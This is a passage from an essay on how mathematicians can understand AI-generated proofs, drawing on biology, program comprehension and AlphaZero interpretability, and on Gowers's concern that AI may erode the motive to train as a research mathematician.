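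*Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, called the work of Chiang's scientists "oddly familiar" and argued that ordinary science is already rather like it.

### Dissecting a proof

In the early 17th century, William Harvey knew that veins contain valves that let blood flow toward the heart but not away from it. Asking what the valves were for helped him conclude that blood circulates. Biologists also dissect organisms to see how the parts connect, classify them, and disable a gene to see what goes wrong, which they call a knockout experiment. People can do all of this to a proof. The usual proof that √2 is not a fraction is small enough to try it on:

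1. Suppose √2 = a/b, a fraction in lowest terms.
2. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even.
3. A whole number with an even square is itself even, so a = 2c for some c.
4. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², and b is even too.
5. But a fraction in lowest terms can't have an even top and an even bottom.

The proof's anatomy is simple. Line 5 depends on the words "in lowest terms" in line 1, and lines 3 and 4 both use the fact about even squares.

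If we now knock out the words "in lowest terms", lines 2 to 4 still work, but the contradiction at the end disappears, because many fractions have an even top and bottom, such as 6/4. Those words make "both even" impossible. The proof can still be completed without them, though. Halving a and b gives a new fraction that also equals √2, so its top and bottom must be even too. The same argument would let us keep halving forever, which is impossible with whole numbers, so we reach a contradiction again.

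The fact about even squares explains why the proof doesn't work for every number. For √4, line 3 would become "if 4 divides a², then 4 divides a." This is false when a is 2, and √4 is in fact a fraction, 2/1. The line also fails for √12, because 12 divides 36 but not 6. But √12 is still not a fraction, because it equals 2√3 and the original argument works for √3. A knockout therefore shows what one proof depends on, and it can take a second proof to find out whether the theorem depends on it too.

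A proof assistant makes it easy to see which lines of a proof break when a lemma is deleted. When Benjamin Friedman wrote part of the √2 argument in Lean for Proofs and Prompts, Lean underlined in red a faulty line meant to show that a and b have no common factor. If someone deletes a lemma from a working proof, Lean similarly marks every line that cites it. It is more interesting to ask whether anyone can repair the proof without that lemma.

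*ProofLoom* (2026) describes an experiment similar to a gene knockout, but with a whole library removed. Its AI system formalizes results about optimization methods that work with noisy data, and can use a purpose-built library of 1,983 theorems. The researchers repeated four tasks without the library, leaving the system only Lean and Mathlib. Raters scored the finished work on a seven-point scale without knowing which version they had, and gave both versions the same score on all four tasks. Biologists get similar results when other genes compensate for the missing one. Four tasks are very few, and the ratings don't measure how much extra work the system had to do without the library.

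*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares the large-scale anatomy of proofs in 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with that of proofs in Mathlib. An intermediate claim shortens a proof that uses it several times, but usually lengthens a proof that uses it only once. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Mathematicians also state lemmas that they use only once, to divide a long argument into stages, so a claim that adds length may still help a reader, unlike a useless organ.

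Aryal's measurements are also useful for classifying proofs. The mix of logical steps in OpenAI's proofs differed from Mathlib's 5.8 times as much as random samples of Mathlib differed from the rest of the library. Much of the difference came from automatic commands like `grind`, and the figure fell to between 3.4 and 3.9 when Aryal allowed for them. The comparison also didn't control for subject matter, so part of the remaining difference may reflect different topics rather than a machine style. Classifying proofs by their ideas is probably more informative. Roman Sauer did this when he recognized his own trick in two of OpenAI's solutions, much as an anatomist recognizes the same bones in a wing and an arm. The program that sorted the files of the Riemann proof by field had far less knowledge to draw on.

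### Visible steps and hidden purposes

Machine-made proofs are easier to examine than living cells. Biologists can spend years finding out which molecules in a cell affect which others, and their measurements contain errors. A Lean file contains every step of a proof and every dependency, all of them certain. It is also complete and written in a language that people designed, unlike the translations Chiang's scientists have to work with.

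But a reader can see every part of something and still not know what a part is for. Programmers have long had this problem. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, filmed six professionals who had 90 minutes to add a feature to a program for keeping names and addresses. Only three finished in time, even though the program had about 300 lines and some of the six thought its documentation was better than average.

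The program could already delete a record, and the new feature was to restore it. One programmer modeled his code on the code for deleting, which had a line that added 1 to a counter. According to the documentation, the counter held the number of changes made during the session. He guessed that restoring a record was a change and copied the line. But the program used the counter to decide, at the end of a session, whether it had to save the database again. Restoring a record undoes a deletion, so his code should have subtracted 1. He wasn't looking at the part of the program that would have shown him this.

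Letovsky and Soloway distinguish a variable's role from its goal. The counter's role was to hold the number of changes, and its goal was to avoid saving the database unnecessarily. In Lean, the role of every lemma is clear because the lemma's statement is its role, but finding the lemma's goal may require looking at files thousands of lines away. Number theorists are still in this position with the long chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof.

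*Understanding in Mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2023) argues that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. This is easiest to picture when a person made the plan. An AI system may have reached its proof partly by trial and error, in which case readers might reconstruct a plan that nobody ever had. In this respect, the comparison with organisms holds up better than one might expect, because biologists routinely ask what unplanned structures are for. William Harvey, for example, was right to ask this about the valves in veins.

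### Rewriting the proof and questioning its author

A biologist who finds frogs complicated can't build a simpler frog to study instead, but mathematicians often replace a complicated proof with a simpler one. They mostly want to know why a theorem is true, so any good proof will do, whether or not it resembles the machine's. For example, readers who want to know why the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false can start with Mazor and Pass's short refutation and ignore OpenAI's.

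Software can now do some of the rewriting. In *Par for the Proof* (2026), an AI model proposes changes to a working Lean proof, and Lean measures the length of each new version and the effort needed to check it. *OPAL* (2026) compares such rewriting with the work of Mathlib's human contributors. When these contributors shorten a proof, they typically change one file and delete seven lines, partly because other people have to review the change. Without that restriction, AI agents sometimes removed thousands of words and symbols from the surrounding code where a person had removed a few dozen.

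Letovsky himself, who wrote his doctoral thesis on automating the understanding of programs, thinks rewriting could make AI proofs comprehensible. His thesis software searched a program for familiar patterns from a library and replaced each with a short reference to the pattern. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests doing the same to proofs. A machine's proof may have equivalent versions that are easier to follow, and the easiest may be the shortest one written in terms of concepts mathematicians already know. The idea fits the much shorter rewrite of the Riemann proof. It also suggests why an AI proof can be hard to read. If the AI repeats the same pattern fifty times without naming it, readers have to notice the repetition themselves.

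The one-word `grind` proof on Lean's home page shows that length can't be the only criterion, and Letovsky allows that there may be others. Still, for anyone who has to read a formal proof, comparing it to a program is more practical than comparing it to an organism, because programmers already rewrite code to make it easier to read.

People can put questions to an AI system, which they can't do with a frog. In October a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on an account that Lance Fortnow had asked Claude for a better-written version of OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture and got one. Claude hadn't found that proof, so this was more like asking a colleague who had read the paper than asking its author. OpenAI hadn't released the model that found the proof, so outsiders couldn't question that model. Even if they could, its answer might be a plausible story rather than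 a record of how it reached the proof. This matters less to someone who wants to understand the theorem, because they can check the story against the proof.

### Is mathematics becoming an observational science?

The science journalist Elise Cutts prefers a comparison with astronomy. In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) writes that mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one", both finding results and interpreting them. AI separates the two jobs, and she expects mathematics after AI to look much more like natural science.

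Aryal makes a similar comparison to the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe spent decades recording the positions of planets and stars but couldn't find a simple description of how Mars moves. Johannes Kepler used Brahe's records to show that Mars's orbit is an ellipse, and Isaac Newton later derived Kepler's laws from a theory of forces. Large collections of formal proofs could be like Brahe's records, containing patterns that someone else has to find and explain.

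The comparison works better for the division of labor than for the evidence. Brahe's observations had errors, and a new observation can overturn an astronomical theory, but a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would rule out ever finding a nontrivial zero of the zeta function off the critical line. A proof also contains at least one complete argument for why the theorem is true, however hard it is to follow, while a list of positions contains no reasons.

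Mathematics may also have been more like a science all along. *The Second Machine Turn* (Asvin G., 2025) describes mathematicians as people who find surprising patterns in calculations and then build theories to explain them. For example, Leonhard Euler got consistent, useful results by treating the endless sum 1 + 2 + 3 + … as −1/12. The explanation came about a century later, from the theory that extends functions such as the zeta function beyond the region where their sums make sense. If this is right, people have explained puzzling results before, and AI changes how many there are and who finds them.

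### Studying the model instead of the proof

So far the object of study has been the proof, but someone could also examine the numbers inside the neural network that found it. A proof gives a reason why one theorem is true. The network may also contain ways of choosing promising steps that would help with many theorems, and these need not appear in any proof it writes.

The best-known attempt to learn from the inside of a model concerns chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless reports many human chess concepts in the program's network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that this overlap weakened in the deeper layers of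 a different chess network. The early layers encoded ideas such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50% to 65% in the deeper layers.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero's network turns each position it considers into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They searched for a small set of weights on those numbers that gave the preferred line a higher score at every step, and treated each such set as a candidate concept.

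The next two tests removed most of the candidates. To find out whether a concept was teachable, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. To find out whether a concept was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

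Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
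| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. That sacrifice exchanges nine points for six by the usual count, and it loses if the pawn hasn't moved.

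The results are encouraging, but Schut and colleagues call them only a proof of concept. The study tested only four players, and the puzzles may have differed in difficulty. The players may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they compared its progress with that of a version trained on randomly chosen positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. A group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped show whether the particular concepts mattered.

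Another difficulty in applying this method to mathematics is that it produces examples of a concept but no description of it in words. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle and admitted that it wasn't clear exactly what its examples had in common. Asvin G. argues that chess players can manage without such descriptions because the rules never change and they can see from play whether an idea works. Mathematicians need explicit definitions so that other people can combine an idea with their own and use it in new fields. A mathematician who learned from examples to guess a model's next step would gain a useful instinct, but would have to put it into words before anyone else could build on it.

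## Why does Gowers think that expertise could disappear?

Only someone who knows a good deal of mathematics can dissect a machine's proof, rewrite it or recognize an old trick in it. Gowers, a Fields medalist, worries that such people could disappear. He explained why in a July 2026 blog post about the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement of values and recommendations that the International Mathematical Union endorses. Gowers attended the workshop that led to the declaration but didn't sign it, mainly because it took confident positions on several questions he was unsure about, including whether every theorem should belong to a human author.

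### Correct proofs with no authors

Suppose AI systems read the literature on their own and solve many of the problems they find there. Software formalizes the solutions, so nobody seriously doubts that they are correct. No human deserves credit for them or has to answer for mistakes. Gowers asks whether mathematicians should regard such results as a threat.

They might reply that the proofs could be badly written and hard to follow. So Gowers also supposes that LLMs can explain the solutions very well, in as much or as little detail as a reader wants. He doesn't find this particularly hypothetical, because LLMs are already often good at explaining proofs. If people have the theorems, the certainty and the explanations, and only the human author is missing, is there still a reason to resist?

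One obvious objection to this future is that it would take much of the fun out of mathematics. Gowers has spent forty years struggling with problems and would be sad to see that way of life end. But he distrusts this argument, because everyone would have to do mathematics the slow way so that a tiny fraction of the world's population could go on enjoying it. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, agrees in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that we shouldn't keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. He wants to preserve the human ability to understand and explore mathematics.

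Gowers compares theorems without authors to stars, which aren't named after astronomers and mostly have no name at all. People might get used to anonymous theorems in the same way, though he is in no hurry for that to happen. The comparison is limited, because astronomers still get credit for what they find out about stars, and that credit helps them find jobs. So a field can manage without attributing the things it studies to anyone, but it may still have to reward the people who study them.

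### A pandemic that kills only mathematicians

Gowers's main worry is losing mathematical culture, which he illustrates with an imagined pandemic. In a world without AI, a disease kills every mathematician and nobody else. All the books and papers survive, but nobody has any idea what to do with them. He thinks reviving a mathematical tradition would be extremely difficult and take decades. The written record is unchanged, so whatever the survivors lack must have been in the heads of the people who died.

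Now suppose that nobody dies, but AI makes people unwilling to spend years becoming research mathematicians. After a decade or two, the literature might have grown vastly, with no community of experts who understood even part of it. Gowers says that some areas already survive only in old papers nobody reads, and nearly every area would then be in that state.

His argument goes roughly like this:

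1. Much of what mathematicians know is in their heads, and without it people can't do much with the literature.
2. Acquiring this knowledge takes years of effort.
3. People put in those years only if they have a motive.
4. AI may take the motive away.
5. Experts retire and die, so if hardly anyone trains, their knowledge disappears with them.

So the literature could keep growing while nobody can use it. Gowers says only that this might happen, and that we should try very hard to prevent it.

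It's hard to dispute that experts need successors. Strogatz (2026), in *Wimbledon, the U.S. Open, and the future of mathematics*, describes mathematics as a 4,000-year conversation between generations. The timescale of "a decade or two" is more doubtful. Someone who finishes a doctorate at 28 is 48 twenty years later, so even if all training stopped now, many experts in today's mathematics would still be working in 2046. The timescale is more plausible for the mathematics that machines produce in the meantime, which people may never learn.

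The loss could also come sooner if established mathematicians leave. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, partly because he didn't see much future for the kind of research he liked. But Tsimerman was also very worried about the dangers of AI and wanted to work on making it safe, so it isn't clear that he would have left for the first reason alone.

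### What the literature leaves out

A quarter-century earlier, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Gowers had described the kind of knowledge that the pandemic would destroy. His main example is combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements. He argues that its important ideas are usually general principles, often rather vague, instead of precise theorems.

For example, can 100 people attend a party where no ten all know one another and no ten are all strangers? Planning such a party pair by pair looks hopeless. Paul Erdős's idea was to toss a coin for each pair to decide whether they know each other. Any ten people form 45 pairs, and the chance that all 45 tosses come out the same is 1 in 2⁴⁴, or about 1 in 17.6 trillion. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten people from 100, so a random party has on average 0.98 groups of ten who all know one another or are all strangers.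 Since the average is less than one, at least one possible party has no such group.

Erdős used this method to prove that a party of about 2^(k/2) people can avoid such groups of size k. For groups of ten, the theorem covers a party of only 32 people, but someone who knows the method can plan one for 100.

Gowers remembers the proof as an instruction to choose at random and do the obvious calculations. The principle behind it is that if the best examples seem to be spread out evenly, a random one will probably do well. Anyone who has absorbed this principle can use it on quite different problems, such as finding as many subsets of n objects as possible so that any two of them differ in at least n/3 objects. Gowers says this problem is very easy, but only if you know to choose the subsets at random.

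Gowers wrote the principle down, so students and LLMs can read it. Mathematicians could perhaps save most of their culture by writing more essays like his, but Gowers stresses that some of these principles are hard to state precisely, and a reader still has to learn when to use them. Experts also learn which difficulties recur. When he wrote the essay, Gowers had spent many months trying and failing to improve the known bounds for the party problem. This had convinced him that a clever trick was very unlikely to work, and that a better upper bound would need an argument about the whole party at once. A list of theorems doesn't contain that kind of judgment. People could probably write down much more of what they know than they have, though probably not all of it.

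AI might also shorten the years of training or make some of them unnecessary. Gowers used an AI system called Aristotle to formalize a complicated paper in Lean without knowing any Lean. Losing that reason to learn Lean is fairly harmless, since he wanted a formal proof and got one. But if people learn mathematics mainly to get theorems proved, a machine that proves theorems similarly leaves them with much less reason to learn it.

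### Which mathematicians would lose their motive?

People learn mathematics for different reasons, which is also why Gowers didn't sign the Fields medalists' declaration of September 2026. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, described the declaration as a sign of mathematicians' growing alarm. Gowers shared some of that alarm and agreed that mathematics was in crisis. But in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) didn't fully accept the declaration's claim that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

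Gowers places mathematicians on a spectrum between those who mainly want to solve problems and those who mainly want to understand mathematics. *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* tests where someone stands by asking whether they agree more that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, or that the point of understanding mathematics is to get better at solving problems. Most mathematicians see some truth in both statements, but few agree equally strongly with both. The geometer Michael Atiyah said he had never started with any particular goal except understanding, while Erdős is better known for the enormous number of problems he left behind than for building theories.

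Gowers thought it had been good to have people all along the spectrum. He didn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong, and he feared the community might become bitterly divided. He expected some readers to suspect his motives, so he disclosed that OpenAI had given him early access to some models and free use of its Pro models, but had never paid him.

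The July argument is strongest at one end of the spectrum, for mathematicians who most want to solve hard problems. They lose a great deal if a machine solves those problems first. Someone like Atiyah could still pursue understanding, perhaps with more to understand than ever. Calegari says that even if AI had solved every problem in the Langlands program, a vast web of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields, it would no more have "solved number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry. That should reassure people like Atiyah, but it is less comforting to someone who had hoped to solve one of those problems.

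AI may therefore take away problem-solvers' motive for doing mathematics but not theory-builders'. Gowers thinks mathematics needs both groups, so it would still suffer. He describes how theory-builders sometimes reduce a problem to a difficult core that they call "essentially combinatorics", which is the sort of difficulty that attracts problem-solvers. A machine might deal with that core, but the problem-solvers who would have understood it best may no longer be around.

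### Would curiosity be enough?

Some people might go on training out of curiosity alone. Sinclair (2026), in *Free Inquiry in Mathematics*, argues that curiosity is good in itself, even when it leads to no discovery. Someone might play with a question for ten minutes, test it on a silly example or put it to a machine, and then move on. Shalit (2026), in *What's not new*, adds that pure mathematicians should be used to working without much of an audience, since even some of their most celebrated results matter only to a handful of other mathematicians. If people could devote their lives to such work before AI, they didn't depend on wide recognition.

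This is a good reason to think that mathematics will survive as a pastime. But Gowers is asking about the years it takes to become an expert, which require much more than ten minutes of curiosity. Most people also need a salary during those years, and universities have relied heavily on new theorems when deciding whom to pay. The handful of colleagues who care about a result are the people Gowers is afraid of losing, and without them it might have no readers.

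Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher in India, writes in *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he enjoys discovering an idea for himself even if somebody already knows it, but is even happier when it seems to be new. If others are like him, AI would weaken their motive without destroying it, and some would no longer find the long training worthwhile.

Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, remembers fellow students who could understand new ideas but took much longer than the best in the class. Almost all of them eventually gave up their dream of doing research. Sahai expects that every mathematician will now learn how it feels to be unable to keep up. His memory only partly supports Gowers, because those students had faster classmates who might want the same jobs, and it may be easier to accept being slower than a machine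 when everyone else is too.

More encouragingly, Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, found mathematicians' responses to AI on two leading blogs generally positive, even though everyone recognized that their working lives would change. But established mathematicians have already trained, so it would be more informative to know how many students start doctorates over the next few years, and how many finish.

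### Chess and Go

Chess players kept training after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Go players did the same after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Young people still spend years mastering both games, although they know they will never beat the best machines. This looks like direct evidence against Gowers's claim about motive, and the comparison is popular. Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved in the events around the Navier–Stokes result, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

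In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) think the advice that mathematicians should keep playing is partly right. They cite the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that winning is not the whole purpose of a game. Hardly anyone plays Twister to win, and someone can play a fine game of Go and lose.

However, mathematics differs from these games in ways that affect people's motivation. Every game of chess starts afresh, and organizers can ban computers, but a solved mathematical problem does not become open again. Mathematicians could agree to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI, but none of them could now be the first to prove it. The best chess players can also earn a living because the public likes to watch people compete, but few pure mathematicians could support themselves that way.

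De Toffoli and Duede reject the idea that mathematics is a game that AI can win. Besides solving problems, mathematicians develop concepts, ask new questions, connect distant fields and teach, so a machine that settles a problem can leave some of the most interesting work undone. Chess and Go therefore show that people will train for years to do something a machine does better, but not that they will do so after the reward they wanted has disappeared and nobody has replaced it.

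### Could AI bring a lost field back?

If expertise disappeared, an LLM that could explain any paper to anyone might help people recover it much faster than the survivors of Gowers's pandemic could. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes using AI to repair and formalize the existing literature. A forgotten field's papers could then be in better order than the old papers people neglect now, although the plan depends on mathematicians still being around to do the work.

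After the pandemic, many people might want to learn mathematics but would have no teachers, so an AI tutor would help them enormously. If people stop training because of AI, a better tutor may do little to help, because they could have excellent teachers and still see no reason to learn.

Still, this objection weakens Gowers's conclusion. If a later generation could recover a field in a few years with the help of AI, the loss of expertise need not be permanent. But somebody would have to know that the field existed and think it worth recovering, and today people learn this mostly from experts who love the subject.

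### Person A and Person B

Gowers's remedy is to change what mathematicians get credit for. Suppose Person A gets an LLM to solve an important open problem with a single prompt, and the solution is written in Lean, so nobody doubts that it is correct. Person B then works through the solution and writes an explanation that teaches other mathematicians its ideas. Gowers thinks we will want B to get "the lion's share of the credit".

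Mathematicians now admire people for their talent, insight, speed and hard work, though Gowers would prefer them to care less about speed. The credit they gave B would be more like the gratitude they already feel toward someone who writes a beautiful textbook that makes a whole area coherent and accessible. Gowers suggests that future research mathematicians might choose a part of the "vast sea" of AI-generated mathematics and write a book that lets others enjoy it.

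A may need little more than access to a good model and a famous problem to type in. B has to know enough mathematics to see what matters in the solution, which takes years of training. If mathematicians reward B, people will again have a reason to train, even though machines find the proofs.

The unit-distance disproof comes close to a real example, with OpenAI's model in the place of A. Gowers, who was one of the people who explained the solution, says that nobody has credited it to a human and nobody should, but that those who explained it did a wonderful job. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, likewise wants universities to give "motivated explanations" the sort of credit they have traditionally given to proofs of open problems.

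This fits what Gowers wrote about combinatorics about 25 years ago. He argued that the results that last are the ones people can organize coherently and explain concisely to later generations. He also thinks the present system rewards a few people generously, himself included, but does too little for many others whose less visible work keeps mathematics going.

The remedy may not appeal to mathematicians at both ends of Gowers's spectrum, though. Someone who mainly wants to understand may enjoy writing a wonderful explanation, but a born problem-solver who would have spent ten years proving a theorem may not spend that long explaining a machine's proof, however grateful the readers are. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Gowers asked why anybody else should care if a person spends years understanding a difficult area and never uses that understanding. Person B does use it, to help others,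 but many problem-solvers didn't go into mathematics for that. Gowers also doubts that explaining will remain a job for humans.

Mathematicians need salaries as well as gratitude, so a lot depends on whether institutions cooperate. Litt, in *The End of Mathematics* (2026), tells a story, which he says is not a prediction, in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI has become far better than people at mathematics. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), he explains that human understanding stalls in that story because of how institutions are designed. He expects mathematicians to avoid this future, but thinks it will plausibly happen if universities don't adapt. Gowers, who calls Litt one of the wisest commentators on the subject, found that their views overlapped significantly. If Litt is right, universities could, along with AI, do much of the damage to the motive for expertise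 if they keep rewarding people for what machines now do easily.

### How soon, and how does Gowers feel about it?

Gowers expects AI to eventually surpass people in every part of mathematics, including posing problems and building theories. In July he thought this might happen within two or three years, but he thought it possible that people would "get lucky" and keep doing interesting mathematics with AI for quite a bit longer. He wrote this before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. He also warned that his views kept changing, largely because the speed of progress had surprised him.

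Gowers knows that he has a reputation for celebrating these developments, and says that when he calls an AI solution remarkable, he means only that he found it very surprising. He has twice seen GPT-5.6 Pro solve, at the first attempt, a problem that he liked very much and had thought hard about. His much younger collaborators had prompted the model with his approval. He says this felt strange and not particularly pleasant, but he was also quite pleased to have the solutions. He has often felt similarly when another mathematician solved a problem he was fond of.

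Gowers has lost part of the motive for his own research too. His group in Cambridge tries to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people find proofs, and he had hoped that this would extend what computers could do. "That ship has sailed now," he writes, "and that saddens me." He still thinks the research is worth doing, because he wants to know how people find proofs, but he admits that it has become harder to convince others of its value.

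Gowers would have preferred this to happen more slowly, but sees no practical way to slow it down. The uncertainty about timing is harder on people who haven't yet trained. A student who begins a doctorate in 2027 may not look for a permanent job until well into the 2030s, and has to judge now whether anyone will still want the skills they learn.

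## How is mathematical expertise formed, and how has it been lost?

Students mostly learn mathematical research by doing it. A doctoral supervisor looks for an unsolved problem that a beginner might solve, because a student learns little from one that is too easy and may get nowhere for years with one that is too hard. LLMs can now solve many of the problems in between.

### Problems for beginners

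Papers in combinatorics often introduce a new quantity and ask more questions about it than their authors have time to consider. Some of those questions turn out to be fairly easy, and these used to suit first-time researchers, who would be hugely encouraged to solve an officially open problem. Gowers (2026) gave several such questions to OpenAI's model in the spring and describes what happened in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*.

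They came from a paper by Mel Nathanson about adding up pairs of numbers from a set, where a number may also pair with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} gives only seven different sums, 0 to 6, which is the fewest that four numbers can give. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} gives ten, which is the most. Nathanson had shown that k numbers, all below 2ᵏ, can give any number of sums between the fewest and the most, and he asked whether smaller numbers would be enough.

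ChatGPT took 17 minutes to show that the numbers in a set of size k need only grow like k². Powers of 2 never give the same sum twice when added in pairs, but they grow much faster than necessary. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} gives ten different sums, as many as the four powers of 2 from 1 to 8. For ten numbers, powers of 2 go up to 512, while another set with no repeated sums goes up to only 55. Mathematicians have long known about such sets. Gowers thinks the idea of using one becomes obvious only after you describe Nathanson's argument in a different way, and a beginner could have learned a lot from finding that description.

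Gowers then asked about sums of more than two numbers. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had spent a summer on a closely related question, and his constructions used numbers that grow exponentially with k. ChatGPT found a construction in which the numbers grow only like a power of k. This took less than two hours, and Gowers says his mathematical input was zero. He judged the result to be "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". To find it, a doctoral student would have had to digest Rajagopal's paper, look for places where it was wasteful and learn the algebraic techniques.

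A student who had done all that would have gained understanding as well as a theorem. Rajagopal, the student who had struggled with the problem, understood ChatGPT's proof better than Gowers, the Fields medalist who had given ChatGPT the problem. Gowers found the write-up hard to read because he hadn't carefully read Rajagopal's paper. Rajagopal could judge the proof both line by line and at the level of ideas. He also picked out the one idea he thought was completely original and explained it in terms his friends in computer science could follow. ChatGPT had needed less than an hour, and Rajagopal said he would have been very proud to come up with that idea after a week or two.

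Gowers concludes that training beginners has become harder. A student used to have to prove something new that somebody found interesting, and now has to prove something that LLMs can't. He adds that students can use LLMs too, so they need only prove something that an LLM can't prove by itself. He also says combinatorics may be a special case, because combinatorialists usually start from a question. In other fields, people often start from a set of related ideas and see where it leads, which requires a sense of what is interesting, and he doesn't know how good LLMs will be at that.

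He expected these comments to go out of date within months, and they did. By August OpenAI had solved a problem in combinatorics that Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. Goldberg writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that in the month or two after the end of July, a single prompt became enough to solve some difficult problems, including some she had tried and failed to solve. She worries that AI, combined with the way mathematicians judge one another, will leave no room for the young people who would otherwise lead the subject in 20 years. Working with an LLM helps a beginner less as the models improve, because the beginner has less to add.

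Students don't have time to wait for AI's effects on mathematics to settle. *What should we tell our students?* (Lozano-Robledo, 2026) includes a message from an undergraduate who had wanted an academic career and was now at a loss. Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026) describes doctoral students as the people most affected by AI, both professionally and psychologically.

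### What a failed attempt can teach

When Gowers was about 11 he heard about Fermat's Last Theorem and tried to prove it. He decided to start with cubes, not knowing that Leonhard Euler had dealt with that case more than 200 years earlier. Then he simplified the problem again and asked only why the difference between two consecutive cubes is never a cube. He wrote out some differences and stared at them, and at some point he had the idea of taking the differences of the differences:

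```
Cubes               1     8     27    64    125   216
Differences            7     19    37    61    91
Second differences        12    18    24    30
Third differences            6     6     6
```

The second differences go up by 6 each time, so the third differences are all 6. In the same way, fourth powers lead to a row of 24s, and kth powers lead to a row of k!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Gowers found this rule by experiment. Algebra explains it, because each round of subtraction removes the highest power of n. For cubes, the difference between n³ and (n + 1)³ is 3n² + 3n + 1, the next difference is 6n + 6, and the one after that is 6.

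This is far from a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and it doesn't even show why the numbers 7, 19, 37 and so on are never cubes. But because of those "happy hours", Gowers understood later lessons on difference sequences and polynomials much better. He had also practised replacing a hopeless problem with an easier one and repeating an operation to see what happens, both of which research mathematicians do all the time.

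Gowers warns that he has reconstructed the story from a few memories half a century old. He also went on to win a Fields Medal, and another child might have given up after the first row. If he had been able to ask an LLM, he might have learned at once that Euler had solved the problem, and he might have stopped there. He might equally have received suggestions for more patterns to look for.

In May he claimed more generally that solving hard problems gives people an insight into problem-solving that they don't get from reading other people's solutions. He expects people with this experience to be better at solving problems with AI too, just as people with a solid grasp of arithmetic are better at noticing when a calculator's answer seems wrong.

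### Experiments on learning with AI

Nobody can rerun Gowers's childhood with a chatbot, but researchers have compared people who learned something with AI and people who learned it without.

The best-known experiment took place in a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a tutoring version given instructions designed to protect learning, and some without AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. When the AI was no longer available, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had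 AI. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm, but the improvement in practice grades was still a poor guide to what pupils could do alone. Knowledge at Wharton adds that pupils who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

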